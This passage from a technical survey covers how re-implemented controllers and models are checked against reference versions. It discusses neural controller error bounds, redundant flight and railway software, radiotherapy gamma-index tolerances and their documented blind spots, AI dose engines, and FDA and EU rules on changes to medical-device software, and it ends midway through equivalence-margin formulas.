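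The difference between the two versions is much larger over longer runs. By the same formula, the bound never exceeds about 2.02 in the altered version but reaches about 30,000 after 100 steps in the original. A bound of 30,000 is useless for a rocket that starts at a height of 60 and a speed of 40. At that speed, the rocket would need 1,500 steps to reach the ground, so ten steps cover less than 1% of the descent.

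In the simulated landings, the actual gaps were always smaller than the bound, and the difference was greatest when h was above 1. The lane-keeping example shows one reason. Without steering, the car's distance from the centre would stay the same, so ‖A‖ is 1. Steering removes a tenth of that distance, so the true factor is 0.9. But L measures only the strength of the steering, not its direction, so h is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. The bound therefore grows without limit, even though the car never strays more than 10 cm.

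In the rocket experiment, ε had to be so large because the networks had different sizes and were trained separately. A careful re-implementation could have an ε of one millionth. If L is still 1, the 100-step bound for the original rocket falls from 30,000 to about 0.015. The bound still reaches about 225 after 200 steps, so higher precision only delays the point at which it becomes useless.

Habeeb and colleagues check conformance by combining both networks into a larger one that outputs two numbers, the difference in input and the difference in output. An existing verification tool then searches for a pair of inputs that breaks the conformance rule. For eight pairs of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each check took less than a second. For the larger rocket networks, the tool usually found violations within seconds but took longer to prove that none existed.

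The bound can extend a safety proof to a new controller. If the reference always stays at least a distance α from any unsafe state for k steps, and the gap after each of those steps is less than α, the target is also safe for those steps. In practice, this suits short manoeuvres and systems that settle quickly on their own.

### Proving safety with an error at every step

A target can also be safe without staying close to the reference's path. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) prove that a controller stays safe for an unlimited time even if every command contains an error up to a fixed size. They look for a condition that guarantees safety, is true at the start, and stays true after a step if it was true before it. They then need to check only one step, for every possible state and error.

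They illustrate this with a robot at distance p from a wall. Once per unit of time, it chooses its speed towards the wall:

v = M − 100 / (p + 10)

The robot is safe if its next distance, p − v, is not negative. With M = 10, the speed is exactly zero at the wall. This is safe in exact arithmetic, but any error towards the wall there causes a collision. Braking earlier does not prevent this if the robot can only move forwards, because repeated errors can still push it into the wall.

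With M = 9.5, a robot at the wall backs away at a speed of 0.5. If its sensor reads 0.25 too high, it backs away at 0.256. If its motor also adds 0.25 towards the wall, it still backs away at 0.006. Teuber and colleagues proved that the robot is safe for all errors up to 0.25 in both the sensor and the speed.

This tolerance comes directly from a safety proof, and engineers can use it to make the controller faster. A 32-bit version had a rounding error of at most 0.0000054 and took 68 processor cycles. Because the proof holds for errors up to 0.25, an automatic tool could reduce the numbers to 17 bits or fewer, which cut the time to 30 cycles. A real project could not use the whole 0.25 for rounding, because it also has to cover the motor's inaccuracy.

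Teuber and colleagues then applied the method to a cruise-control network with 256 hidden units and more than 12,000 parameters. An earlier proof had shown that its rules were safe in exact arithmetic, but the rules assumed that the car could always brake at exactly its maximum strength, so the proof no longer held with even a small braking error. After revising the rules, the researchers proved the network safe for acceleration errors of up to 1.0 in the model's units. This proof took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for exact arithmetic.

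Another version of the cruise control chooses between braking, holding its speed relative to the car in front, and accelerating. A small error in the network's scores can change this choice. Teuber and colleagues allow such changes but prove that every action that could result from score errors of up to 0.01 is safe. For a controller, this is more useful than Top-1 equivalence, which fails when the two implementations choose different actions, even if both are harmless, and does not detect a dangerous action that both choose.

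The method also worked for two networks that advise pilots on how to avoid another aircraft, although the full set of networks they belong to is unsafe. The guarantees hold only as far as the physics model is accurate, and engineers must first prove that a set of control rules is safe.

The worst-case rounding analysis also seems very conservative. The tool needed 31- and 32-bit numbers even to guarantee an error below 1.0 in the first cruise-control network.

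### Comparing two programs during operation

Some safety-critical systems run two programs side by side and compare them throughout their service life. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe the system that controls the Airbus A310's slats and flaps, the movable wing surfaces that provide extra lift for take-off and landing. Two different programs run on separate microprocessors, and a comparator continuously checks their outputs. If the outputs differ by more than a threshold, the system disconnects after a preset delay. Backup procedures then allow the crew to continue the flight and land safely.

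The threshold and the delay allow for different kinds of harmless disagreement. The two microprocessors do not run in step, so one may read a sensor slightly later than the other. Suppose the flaps move at 2 degrees per second and the readings are up to 0.05 seconds apart. The outputs then differ by up to 0.1 degrees while the flaps are moving, so the threshold must be higher than that. When the pilot moves the lever to a new setting, the outputs may differ by several degrees until the slower program also reads the new setting. A delay longer than 0.05 seconds prevents this brief difference from disconnecting the system.

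A threshold that is too tight or a delay that is too short will disconnect a healthy system, which gives the crew extra work and takes away a working function. Looser settings let a real fault act for longer. If a fault drives the flaps at 2 degrees per second, a delay of half a second allows another degree of movement after the difference crosses the threshold. Engineers therefore need to know how large a difference healthy programs produce and how much movement the aircraft can tolerate.

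A Lockheed-Georgia report for the US Federal Aviation Administration described a different arrangement, in which four versions of flight-control software vote on intermediate results and their computers synchronise at every vote. This removes most of the timing difference, so the tolerance can be tighter, but the faster computers have to wait for the slowest. If all four then continue from the agreed value, differences cannot build up from one vote to the next.

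How tight a threshold can be also depends on what happens after a disagreement. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points and signals in the Gothenburg area, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed. A false alarm delays trains but leaves them in a safe state, so the comparison can be strict. A car's steering has no equivalent safe state, because switching it off at speed is dangerous.

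Rounding caused false alarms in research on redundant software too. Knight and Leveson gave all 27 of their programmers the same function for comparing numbers at limited precision, because in an earlier experiment with the same missile-warning problem, different orders of calculation had made correct programs appear to fail. Such a function makes disagreements near a threshold rarer, but Brilliant and colleagues later proved that it cannot rule them out.

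Like a tolerance test, a comparator cannot detect a mistake that both programs make. Even independently written programs can share mistakes. Knight and Leveson found inputs on which eight of their 27 programs failed together. Running a reference and its re-implementation side by side in a vehicle can still reveal a hardware fault or an error in the conversion.

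## How radiotherapy sets dose tolerances, and what they have missed

Radiotherapy treats tumours with beams of radiation. In intensity-modulated radiotherapy, narrow metal leaves shape each beam so that the dose is high in the tumour and falls steeply at its edge. Planning software calculates the dose in every part of the body. Before treatment, clinics commonly deliver the planned beams to a *phantom*, a plastic block or cylinder with film or detectors inside, and compare the measured dose with the calculated one. They accept the plan if the two doses agree within a fixed tolerance at enough points.

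Medical physicists have used tolerance tests for radiotherapy doses since the 1990s, long enough to learn which errors they miss. The tests compare a calculated dose with a measured one, so the differences include errors in the machine, the detectors and the position of the phantom. Researchers now also use the same measure to compare doses calculated by AI models with those from conventional programs.

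### The gamma index

Subtracting one dose from the other works well where the dose is nearly uniform. At the edge of a tumour, the dose may change by 5% per millimetre, so a harmless shift of 1 mm produces a 5% difference. Physicists can instead measure the distance to the nearest point with the same dose. That works at a steep edge, but in a uniform region a tiny dose difference can make that distance large.

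The *gamma index*, which Daniel Low and colleagues introduced in 1998, combines the two measures. For a measured dose at point p, the software searches the calculated doses at nearby points q for the smallest value of a combined distance:

γ(p) = min over q of √( |q − p|² / Δd² + (calculated dose at q − measured dose at p)² / ΔD² )

Here Δd is the permitted distance and ΔD is the permitted dose difference. The point passes if γ is at most 1. A 3%/2 mm criterion sets ΔD to 3%, usually of the maximum dose, and Δd to 2 mm.

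Suppose the maximum dose is 2 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose), so ΔD is 0.06 Gy. At one point near the edge of the tumour, the measured dose is 1.00 Gy and the calculated dose is 1.10 Gy. The calculated dose falls by 0.10 Gy per millimetre towards the outside, so the search in that direction gives:

| Distance from the point | Calculated dose | Dose difference | Combined distance |
|---|---|---|---|
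| 0 mm | 1.10 Gy | 0.10 Gy | 1.67 |
| 0.5 mm | 1.05 Gy | 0.05 Gy | 0.87 |
| 0.9 mm | 1.01 Gy | 0.01 Gy | 0.48 |
| 1 mm | 1.00 Gy | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 mm | 0.90 Gy | −0.10 Gy | 1.94 |

The smallest value is about 0.48, so the point passes even though the two doses there differ by 5% of the maximum. In the middle of the tumour, where the calculated dose is uniform, a difference of 0.10 Gy would give a γ of 1.67 and the point would fail.

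The *pass rate*, the share of points that pass, depends heavily on whether the 3% is taken of the maximum dose or of the dose at each point (the local dose). A difference of 0.06 Gy is 3% of a 2 Gy dose to the tumour but 15% of a 0.4 Gy dose to a healthy organ nearby, so using the local dose is stricter. In *Tolerance limits and methodologies for IMRT measurement-based verification QA*, Miften, Olch and colleagues (2018) cite measurements of 79 head-and-neck beams whose pass rate at 3%/3 mm was 93.5% using the maximum dose and 70.6% using the local dose. They recommend the maximum dose because using the local dose requires unrealistic accuracy where the dose is low.

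The pass rate also depends on which points the analysis includes. In one artificial test case, a region around the beam received 4% of the maximum dose. At 3%/2 mm, the pass rate was 90.2% when the analysis included points down to 4% of the maximum, and 63.1% when it excluded everything below 5.5%. The lower cut-off raised the pass rate almost entirely by adding points in this low-dose region, where agreement hardly mattered.

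### Tolerance limits and action limits

Miften and colleagues, writing as Task Group 218 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, recommend two limits on the pass rate. Both limits use a 3%/2 mm criterion and include only points that receive at least 10% of the reference dose. The *tolerance limit* marks the edge of normal operation, within which only random errors occur. The *action limit* marks the point beyond which the patient may be at risk of harm and the clinic has to act.

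| Pass rate | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Normal operation | Treat, after reviewing any failed points |
| 90% to 95% | The process may have changed | Look for the cause and decide whether to act |
| Below 90% | Possible harm to the patient | Find out where the failed points lie before deciding |

A plan below 90% may still be acceptable if the failed points are where the difference is clinically unimportant. If they are spread through the tumour or a critical organ, at clinically relevant doses, the clinic should not use the plan. The task group also asks physicists to check the largest γ and the share of points above 1.5, because a point that fails with a γ of 1.01 may have a dose only 0.03 percentage points outside the tolerance.

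With two limits, a clinic can investigate a small change before it becomes dangerous. A team that regularly rebuilds an AI model could likewise set one limit that prompts an investigation and a looser one that blocks the release.

The task group based its numbers on published results and its members' experience, so they mostly reflect what clinics can achieve. Ideally, the criterion would depend on the organ. The report gives the example of a dose tolerance of 3% for a tumour and 10% for some muscle, and a distance tolerance of 2 mm at the edge of the spinal cord and 5 mm or more in muscle. But a phantom has no organs, and the dose pattern inside it differs from the one in the patient, so clinics use a single criterion. In 2003, Low and a colleague used 5% instead of 3% because so many points in ordinary treatments exceeded 3%.

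### Limits from a clinic's own record

Clinics can also calculate limits from their own past results. Let m be the average pass rate, s its standard deviation and R the average absolute difference between one result and the next. The task group's formulas are then

action limit = 100 − (β / 2) · √(s² + (m − 100)²), with β = 6

tolerance limit = m − 2.66 · R

The task group works through an example of 20 plans with an average pass rate of 96.66%, a standard deviation of 1.739 and an average difference between consecutive plans of 1.905. The square root of the variance plus the squared distance between the average and 100% is 3.77, so the action limit is 100 − 3 × 3.77, or 88.7%. The tolerance limit is 96.66 − 2.66 × 1.905, or 91.6%. A second set of 20 plans, with a lower average and more variation, has an action limit of 84.1% and a tolerance limit of 86.2%.

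A clinic with a worse record therefore gets looser limits. Miften and colleagues acknowledge that exceeding a local action limit does not necessarily mean harm, and they tell clinics whose limit falls well below 90% to improve their process. The formula detects change well, but a fault present from the start counts as normal.

The formula can give limits that no physician would defend when it is applied to single organs. Zarros, Patatoukas and colleagues (2025), in *From 2D to 3D gamma passing rate tolerance and action limits*, used it on 30 head-and-neck plans. The action limit for the target (the tumour plus a safety margin) was 49.6%, so about half the target could fail before the clinic had to act. Their tolerance limits are unusable because several are slightly higher than the average pass rate, which the formula cannot produce. This would happen if they had averaged the steps with their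 signs, so that rises and falls cancelled.

Local limits are still useful where no general ones exist. *Implementing log file‐based patient‐specific QA for VMAT plans* (2026) applies the formulas to a method that recalculates the dose from the treatment machine's log files.

### Different software, different pass rates

The gamma index has a precise definition, but programs do not all calculate it the same way. In 2014, the task group surveyed nine commercial products. Three did not interpolate between calculated doses, and the fixed search distances ranged from 3 to 30 mm.

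Whether a point passes can depend on interpolation. In the worked example, the best match was about 0.9 mm away. If the software calculates doses only every 2 mm and does not interpolate, it compares the measured dose with those at 0 and 2 mm. The smallest value is then 1.67, so a point that should pass fails. The task group recommends a spacing of at most a third of the permitted distance.

Five companies ran their software on the same pair of dose maps, one calculated from a real treatment plan and one measured on film. The task group compared their results with a benchmark program:

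| Criterion | Benchmark pass rate | Companies' pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| 3%/3 mm | 98.7% | 96.7% to 98.5% |
| 3%/2 mm | 97.1% | 94.5% to 96.5% |
| 2%/2 mm | 93.0% | 87.2% to 92.1% |

At 3%/2 mm, one company's result is below the 95% tolerance limit and the other four are above it. This comparison included points at every dose, so the recommended low-dose cut-off would have changed the figures. Miften and colleagues suspect that the programs differ in how they align the two maps or handle their resolution. They advise clinics to run benchmark cases through their own software. A limit that one clinic has justified with one program may not suit a clinic that uses another.

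### High pass rates with large dose errors

A pass rate measures how many points pass, regardless of where they are, so like an average error it can hide a serious local fault. If the target contains 4% of the points and they all fail, the pass rate can still be 96%. A pass rate can also hide a small error that is present everywhere. If the dose throughout the tumour is too low by 2.9% of the maximum dose, γ is at most 0.97 and every point there passes. γ is never negative, so it also does not show that the errors are all in the same direction.

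Nelms, Zhen and Tomé (2011), in *Per-beam, planar IMRT QA passing rates do not predict clinically relevant patient dose errors*, tested how well pass rates predict errors in the dose to the patient. They made 96 data sets by introducing four kinds of error, such as the wrong amount of radiation leaking through the metal leaves, into each of 24 head-and-neck plans. They used the error-free versions as simulated measurements and calculated each beam's pass rate at 3%/3 mm, 2%/2 mm and 1%/1 mm. They also calculated the errors in the doses to the tumour, spinal cord, larynx and salivary glands.

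A useful test would give a correlation close to −1 between pass rate and dose error, with higher pass rates for plans with smaller errors. The correlations ranged from −0.295 to 0.653. The strongest were positive, so dose errors grew as the pass rate rose, and some of the largest errors occurred at high pass rates. Many plans with low pass rates had no large error in any organ.

The researchers chose error sizes that gave the pass rates clinics normally see. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about gross faults, and excluding such faults would tend to weaken the correlation. *Assessing Gamma Index Sensitivity to Selected Linear Accelerator Mechanical Errors* (2026) still recommends measuring every new patient's plan, because this can detect a faulty data transfer or the wrong beam energy. But the 2011 result undermines the finer distinction clinics draw between a plan with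 a 96% pass rate and one with a 99% pass rate.

The test has also missed real errors. *Evaluating IMRT and VMAT dose accuracy* (Nelms et al., 2013) describes seven cases from clinics with systematic errors, such as a wrong setting in the planning software or a misaligned phantom. At 3%/3 mm, the pass rates were above 99% for single beams, where the limit at the time was 90%, and between 93.9% and 100% for whole plans, where it was 88%. Yet the errors reduced the estimated dose coverage of the target by up to 5.5% and changed the dose at some points by up to 31.5%.

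The researchers found these errors with stricter criteria, dose profiles and three-dimensional dose reconstructions. *Real-world examples of sensitivity failures of the 3%/3mm pass rate metric* (Nelms, Jarry and colleagues, 2013), a conference paper on five cases, reports that four of the errors were easy to correct once found. The researchers picked the cases to illustrate failures, so the cases do not show how often such errors occur.

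A centre in Houston independently checks clinics by sending them a standard head-and-neck phantom, which they irradiate and return. Miften and colleagues cite a study of 855 such irradiations, in which the clinics' own test results were poor at predicting which phantoms would fail.

They also cite two experiments on the position of the metal leaves. In one, the team used a 3%/3 mm criterion and a 90% limit and could detect only errors larger than 2 mm. In the other, a systematic 1 mm error in complex plans changed the dose to the most heavily irradiated 0.1 cm³ of the spinal cord and brain stem by 12% on average. The plans and equipment differed, but together the results suggest that the test can miss errors that greatly change the dose to a critical organ.

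### Tighter criteria

The most common response has been to tighten the criterion. In 2018, the task group moved from the earlier 3%/3 mm to 3%/2 mm and suggested 2%/1 mm or 1%/1 mm for finding subtle errors. *Patient‐specific quality assurance for extremely small field sizes* (2025) supports this for small brain tumours, where 2%/1 mm and 1%/1 mm were the most sensitive of the tested criteria to deliberate errors in the beam's strength and shape. Even so, the pass rate stayed the same or rose for some errors that increased the dose. This can happen if the delivered dose was already slightly too low, because the new error partly cancels the old one.

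A tighter criterion needs a new limit on the pass rate. *Clinical assessment of dedicated SRS detector for dose verification* (2026) reports that 40 plans for small tumours had an average pass rate of 95.4% at 3%/2 mm but only 89.9% at 3%/1 mm. Under the stricter criterion, the average plan would fall just below the 90% action limit.

One way to choose the new limit is to decide which fault the test has to detect. Miften and colleagues describe an experiment on 17 prostate plans, in which researchers added random errors to the positions of the leaves. For each size of error, they looked for the pass rate that best separated the altered plans from the originals:

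| Typical leaf error | Best limit at 3%/3 mm | Best limit at 2%/2 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| 2 mm | 96.5% | 84.6% |
| 1 mm | 98.2% | 89.2% |

At 3%/3 mm, a limit of 90% is too low for all three. The researchers could detect 3 mm errors almost perfectly, but detection was less reliable below 2 mm under every criterion. This approach resembles planting faults in a re-implemented model, and it bases the limit on errors that can occur.

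Any fixed limit also means that a plan scoring near it can pass one test and fail the next. In *Validation of a patient‐specific quality assurance tool for offline analysis* (2025), researchers delivered the same prostate plan twice. It scored 95.6% the first time and 94% the second, on either side of the clinic's 95% limit. The clinic had accepted the plan for treatment.

### Doses organ by organ

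Another response is to calculate how the measured errors would affect the patient. Software can project the differences found in the phantom onto the patient's scan and estimate the dose to each organ. Physicists usually summarise each organ's dose in a *dose-volume histogram*, which shows how much of the organ receives at least a given dose.

Zarros and colleagues used such software to calculate a separate pass rate for each organ at 3%/2 mm:

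| | Head and neck (67 plans) | Prostate (69 plans) |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate in the patient as a whole | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| Lowest pass rate in a target | 53.9% | 71.7% |
| Correlation between phantom and target pass rates | 0.39 | 0.17 |

Both averages are well above the task group's limits, but in the worst head-and-neck plan nearly half the target failed. The phantom pass rate only weakly predicted the target pass rate, and for the prostate plans the correlation could easily be due to chance.

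In *Moving from gamma passing rates to patient DVH-based QA metrics*, Zhen and colleagues (2011) examined 96 head-and-neck plans with deliberate errors. Even γ pass rates calculated for a single organ correlated only weakly to moderately with the errors in that organ's dose. They recommend comparing the organ doses themselves, which have a direct clinical meaning. Their estimates from phantom measurements agreed with the true values, but this was in simulations, where the true values were known. The method also starts from the planning software's own calculation for the patient, so it may not correct an error in how that software treats bone or air.

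*Sensitivity of a helical diode array device to delivery errors* (2012) disputes that the gamma index was at fault. It objects that Nelms, Zhen and Tomé judged each beam separately, although errors in different beams can cancel in the patient. In its small sample, three checks together detected the clinically important errors: testing the whole plan at 3%/2 mm, measuring the absolute dose at the centre, and inspecting where the failures lay. This supports using the three checks together more than it supports relying on a pass rate alone.

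### What clinics do with the results

Tran, Larouche and colleagues (2026, *COMP Report*) surveyed 50 Canadian radiotherapy centres in 2024, and 45 replied. The gamma index was still the main method. Most centres had adopted the 3% dose difference and the 95% tolerance limit, but most still allowed 3 mm instead of the recommended 2 mm for rotating-beam treatments.

Twenty-four of the centres had reduced how often they measured, and 79% of these gave as a reason that they had made enough measurements and found no failure. But a long run of passes is no evidence against errors the test cannot detect. *A six‐year review of more than 13,000 patient‐specific IMRT QA results* (2014) concludes almost the opposite from one clinic's record, warning that a programme without failures may be using methods or limits that are not sensitive enough. About 2.3% of the clinic's plans failed, a rate that stayed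 nearly constant even as agreement improved. The gamma test had found hardly any errors there, while measuring the dose at a single point was much more sensitive.

Canadian clinics most often responded to a failed measurement by repeating it under the same conditions, and least often by making a new plan. Repeating a measurement can reveal a badly placed phantom. But if a borderline plan has a 50% chance of passing each time, allowing a second attempt after a failure raises its chance of being accepted to 75%. Clinics can avoid this bias by recording every attempt and deciding beforehand how to combine the results.

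### Doses calculated by AI

Conventional programs that calculate doses accurately can be slow, so researchers train neural networks to reproduce their results. They usually judge the networks by the gamma index. *Feasibility of a General-Purpose Deep Learning Dose Engine* (2026) reports that its network had an average pass rate above 98% at 3%/2 mm against a clinical planning program, and calls the two nearly indistinguishable for most *voxels*, the small cubes into which the software divides the body.

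The remaining 2% could still matter. Suppose the comparison covers 100,000 voxels, each 2.5 mm wide. The 2,000 that fail add up to 31 cm³, about the size of a ball 4 cm across. They may be harmless if they are scattered along the edges of the beams, but they could also fill a small tumour.

Other recent studies report more than an average. *Optimization of Deep Learning Model for Denoising Dose Profiles in Proton Therapy* (2026) notes that the routine 2%/2 mm criterion no longer exposes the remaining fine-scale errors, and adds a 1%/1 mm criterion. It also reports the lowest pass rate, on the grounds that the worst case matters more to patients than the average. *Angle-Dependent Dose Transformer Algorithm for Fast Proton Therapy Dose Calculations* (2026) combines pass rates at 2%/2 mm with signed dose differences for each organ, which show whether the network predicts too much or too little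 dose.

Tightening the dose tolerance by one percentage point can greatly change the result of a comparison between conventional programs. *Evaluation of ThinkQA (v2.0.1.11) as an online secondary dose check* (2026) reports an independent recalculation of the dose for 226 treatment sessions. In the high-dose region, 93% of sessions reached a pass rate of 95% at 3%/2 mm, but only 25% did at 2%/2 mm. In the two sessions the researchers examined closely, the recalculated dose in the target was consistently higher. A steady offset of between 2% and 3% would produce this pattern and would go undetected under the looser criterion.

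The result of a test also depends on which region is compared. *A physics-informed, plug-and-play dose engine for gradient-based radiotherapy treatment planning* (Simkó, Kronsteiner and colleagues, 2025) compared a conventional physics calculation, written in PyTorch, with a commercial program on 181 prostate plans. The average pass rate was 96.8% at 2%/2 mm, and average doses to the target and organs agreed to within 0.47 Gy, for prescriptions of 42.7 or 60 Gy. The comparison left out the outer centimetre of the body, where the researchers knew their method could be less accurate. This is reasonable for a prostate, which lies deep inside the body, but the result would not apply to a tumour near the skin.

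The distance allowance also needs a new justification when both doses come from software. It exists partly to allow for a misplaced phantom or film, and two programs that use the same scan have no such error. The allowances can add up, too. Suppose a conventional program places the edge of the high-dose region 1.5 mm from its measured position, and a neural network places it 1.5 mm further away. Each comparison passes at 2 mm, but the network is 3 mm from the measurement. As with the error budget for aircraft software, engineers would have to divide the permitted distance between the two comparisons.

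Measuring the network's plans in a phantom would reveal this shift, but most phantoms are uniform. Miften and colleagues point out that measurements in a uniform phantom do not check how a program handles differences in tissue density. A network trained on patient scans could calculate the dose correctly in plastic and still be wrong in a lung, or near a metal implant if its training data did not include one.

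Some uses of AI do not rely on the network's dose for treatment. *A coarse‐to‐fine framework combining deep learning and Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a network that helps choose a patient's position for a type of neutron therapy. Its pass rate in the target was only 89.0% at 3%/3 mm and 77.8% at 2%/2 mm. The network narrows down the positions, and a slower program that simulates individual particles then recalculates the dose. An error in the network's dose can still lead to a worse position.

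## Accepting a changed AI model in a medical device

Many medical AI models detect signs of disease, such as a tumour or a bleed on a scan. A manufacturer that moves one to a new processor, or stores it at lower precision, has to find out whether a regulator must review the new version first and whether the new version still detects as much disease as the old one.

### When a software change needs a new submission

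In the United States, most moderate-risk devices reach the market through a *510(k)*, a submission in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer must file another 510(k) before selling a changed version if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". High-risk devices follow separate rules.

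The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) breaks this test down into questions:

- Is the change purely a cybersecurity fix, with no other effect?
- Does it only restore the device to the specification that the FDA cleared?
- Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the device does not already control, or change a safeguard against such harm?
- Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance that the intended use depends on, including speed and response time?

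The manufacturer usually only has to document a pure security fix or a return to specification. It usually needs a new 510(k) if a change leaves a risk uncontrolled, requires changing a safeguard or significantly affects performance.

The manufacturer makes this assessment before testing the new version. If it decides not to file a submission, it must then confirm that decision with routine tests and reconsider it if any result is unexpected. But if the assessment finds that the change could have a significant effect, the manufacturer must file even if the new version passes every test, including a tolerance test, however tight the tolerance.

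The guidance contains no numerical tolerance. For the kinds of change involved in re-implementing a model, the answer depends mostly on how much code changes and what it affects:

| Change | The FDA's advice |
|---|---|
| New compiler, driver or library | Consider how complex the change is |
| From the language C to C++, with similar code | May need little new code |
| From C to C++, with a different style of programming | If it means a significant rewrite, a new 510(k) is likely |
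| New operating system or hardware platform | Consider the extent of the change and its effect on the device |
| Complete rewrite of the core algorithm | May need a new 510(k), even with the same performance claims and risks |

The FDA also treats major changes to a manufacturer's test scripts as a possible sign that the software has changed a lot. If a team has to loosen the tolerance in its scripts before the target implementation will pass, that may be such a sign. If the hardware changes too, the manufacturer also has to apply a companion guidance for other changes, and must submit a new 510(k) if either guidance calls for one.

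Two of the FDA's examples concern a tolerance. Both involve a surgical robot that has two sets of position sensors and stops if their readings differ by more than a threshold. In the first, the manufacturer reduces false alarms by widening the permitted movement of the instrument's tip. The manufacturer concludes from its own analysis that the wider limit is safe, but it still needs a new 510(k) because it has changed a safeguard against serious harm. In the second, the manufacturer reduces false alarms by improving how the movement is calculated, and the robot still meets the original limit. The question about safeguards therefore does not trigger a new 510(k) for that change.

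By the same reasoning, a re-implemented model that stays within a tolerance the FDA has already reviewed has a much stronger case for not needing a new filing than one that needs a wider tolerance. Quantization is harder to classify. The 2017 guidance does not mention it, but quantization changes the model's weights and may change its detection rate. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer has to file after modifying an algorithm for detecting dangerous heart rhythms in a way that affects its detection rate.

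A manufacturer must compare each new version with the one in the most recently cleared 510(k), so it cannot avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

A manufacturer can also ask for permission in advance by including a *predetermined change control plan* in a marketing submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without filing again. In its webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), the FDA stressed that these plans are optional and that a change must both meet the plan's performance criteria and follow its methods.

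The FDA's advice on change control plans for AI is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025. Under both editions, a plan should describe the changes, give the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their effects. The 2024 text lists updates to compatible hardware, operating systems and cloud infrastructure among the changes that may be suitable, so a plan can cover moving a model to a new platform.

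For each change, the FDA asks the manufacturer to specify the study design, performance measures, acceptance criteria and statistical tests. The test data must represent the patients the device is for and must be separate from the data used to develop the model. If the software controls hardware, the test should include the effect on the hardware.

The manufacturer also has to compare the new version with both the original and the previous version. Suppose the detection rate may fall by up to 1 percentage point per release, and five consecutive releases each lose 0.9 points. Each release is acceptable compared with the one before it, but comparing the fifth with the original would reveal a total loss of 4.5 points.

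If a new version fails a criterion and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record it and not release the version. The manufacturer may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Changing the plan, such as by loosening a criterion after a failure, generally requires a new submission. Departing from the plan would generally make the device illegal to sell.

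The FDA leaves the acceptance criteria to the manufacturer and reviews them with the rest of the plan. It does not prescribe a numerical tolerance or a maximum acceptable loss of performance. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from a forum of medical device regulators, describes good criteria as quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. A limit of 0.001 on the difference between two scores is quantitative, but it is clinically meaningful only if someone has worked out how a difference of that size could affect patients' results.

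More detailed advice may follow. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing this guidance is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

### The European rules

In the European Union, independent organisations called *notified bodies* assess all but the lowest-risk devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer needs its notified body's approval for changes that could affect an approved device's safety or performance. The regulation sets no numerical tolerance for such changes.

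The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would make the process more flexible. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that notified bodies would have to distinguish between changes that need no prior notice, those that need no prior approval and those that need approval. A manufacturer and its notified body could also agree on a change control plan. The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, and Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that this position would exempt certain updates from a full repeat of the conformity assessment.

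IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining medical software, requires manufacturers to analyse each change and repeat any verification that the change has invalidated. It does not specify how close a changed model's outputs must be to the original's, so the manufacturer has to decide whether its original clinical evidence still applies, and may need to measure clinical performance again.

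### Choosing an equivalence margin

For a model that detects a disease, the two basic measures are *sensitivity*, the share of diseased patients it detects, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy. The *equivalence margin* is the largest change in either measure that the manufacturer will accept as unimportant.

An *equivalence* test checks whether the change is within the margin in both directions, while a *non-inferiority* test checks only whether the new version is worse by more than the margin. With a margin of 2 percentage points, the target is non-inferior in sensitivity if the data rule out a fall of 2 points or more. Non-inferiority is usually the right test for sensitivity, since detecting more disease is welcome. But a target can detect more disease by raising more alarms, so specificity needs its own test on healthy patients.

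To justify a margin clinically, engineers and doctors have to work out how many patients it could affect. Suppose a product checks scans from 5,000 patients with bleeding in the brain each year. A fall in sensitivity of 2 percentage points would mean 100 more missed bleeds. If a radiologist reads every scan within the hour, each miss causes a short delay. If the hospital sends patients home when the model finds nothing, some of those 100 could die, and a 2-point margin would be far too large.

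A fall of one percentage point in sensitivity can affect far fewer people than the same fall in specificity. Among 20,000 people who attend screening, perhaps 100 have the disease. A one-point fall in sensitivity would then mean one more missed case, while the same fall in specificity would mean about 200 more false alarms. Which is worse depends on what a missed case leads to and how unpleasant or risky the follow-up tests are.

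The margin should also be smaller than the benefit that justified the product. In its 2016 guidance on drug trials, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness*, the FDA distinguishes the whole effect of the existing treatment from the largest clinically acceptable loss of that effect. Suppose doctors detect 80% of cancers on their own and 86% with the reference implementation. A margin of 6 points on the doctors' detection rate could accept a target that gives them no help, while a margin of 2 points preserves at least two thirds of the benefit.

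As with a numerical tolerance, the manufacturer should choose the margin before it sees the results. It also shouldn't choose a margin just because the available test set is large enough to support it, since the number of scans doesn't determine how much harm is acceptable.

### A paired comparison of 1,000 patients

Suppose the manufacturer runs both implementations on scans from the same 1,000 diseased patients:

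| | Target detects the disease | Target misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference detects the disease | 888 | 12 |
| Reference misses it | 8 | 92 |

The reference detects 900 patients and the target detects 896. The target misses 12 patients that the reference detects and detects 8 that the reference misses, so its sensitivity is 0.4 percentage points lower.

Another 1,000 patients would give a slightly different result, so the manufacturer calculates a lower limit for the true change. With n diseased patients, the formulas are

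change = (gained − lost) / n

standard error = √(gained + lost − (gained − lost)² / n) / n

lower limit = change − 1.645 × standard error

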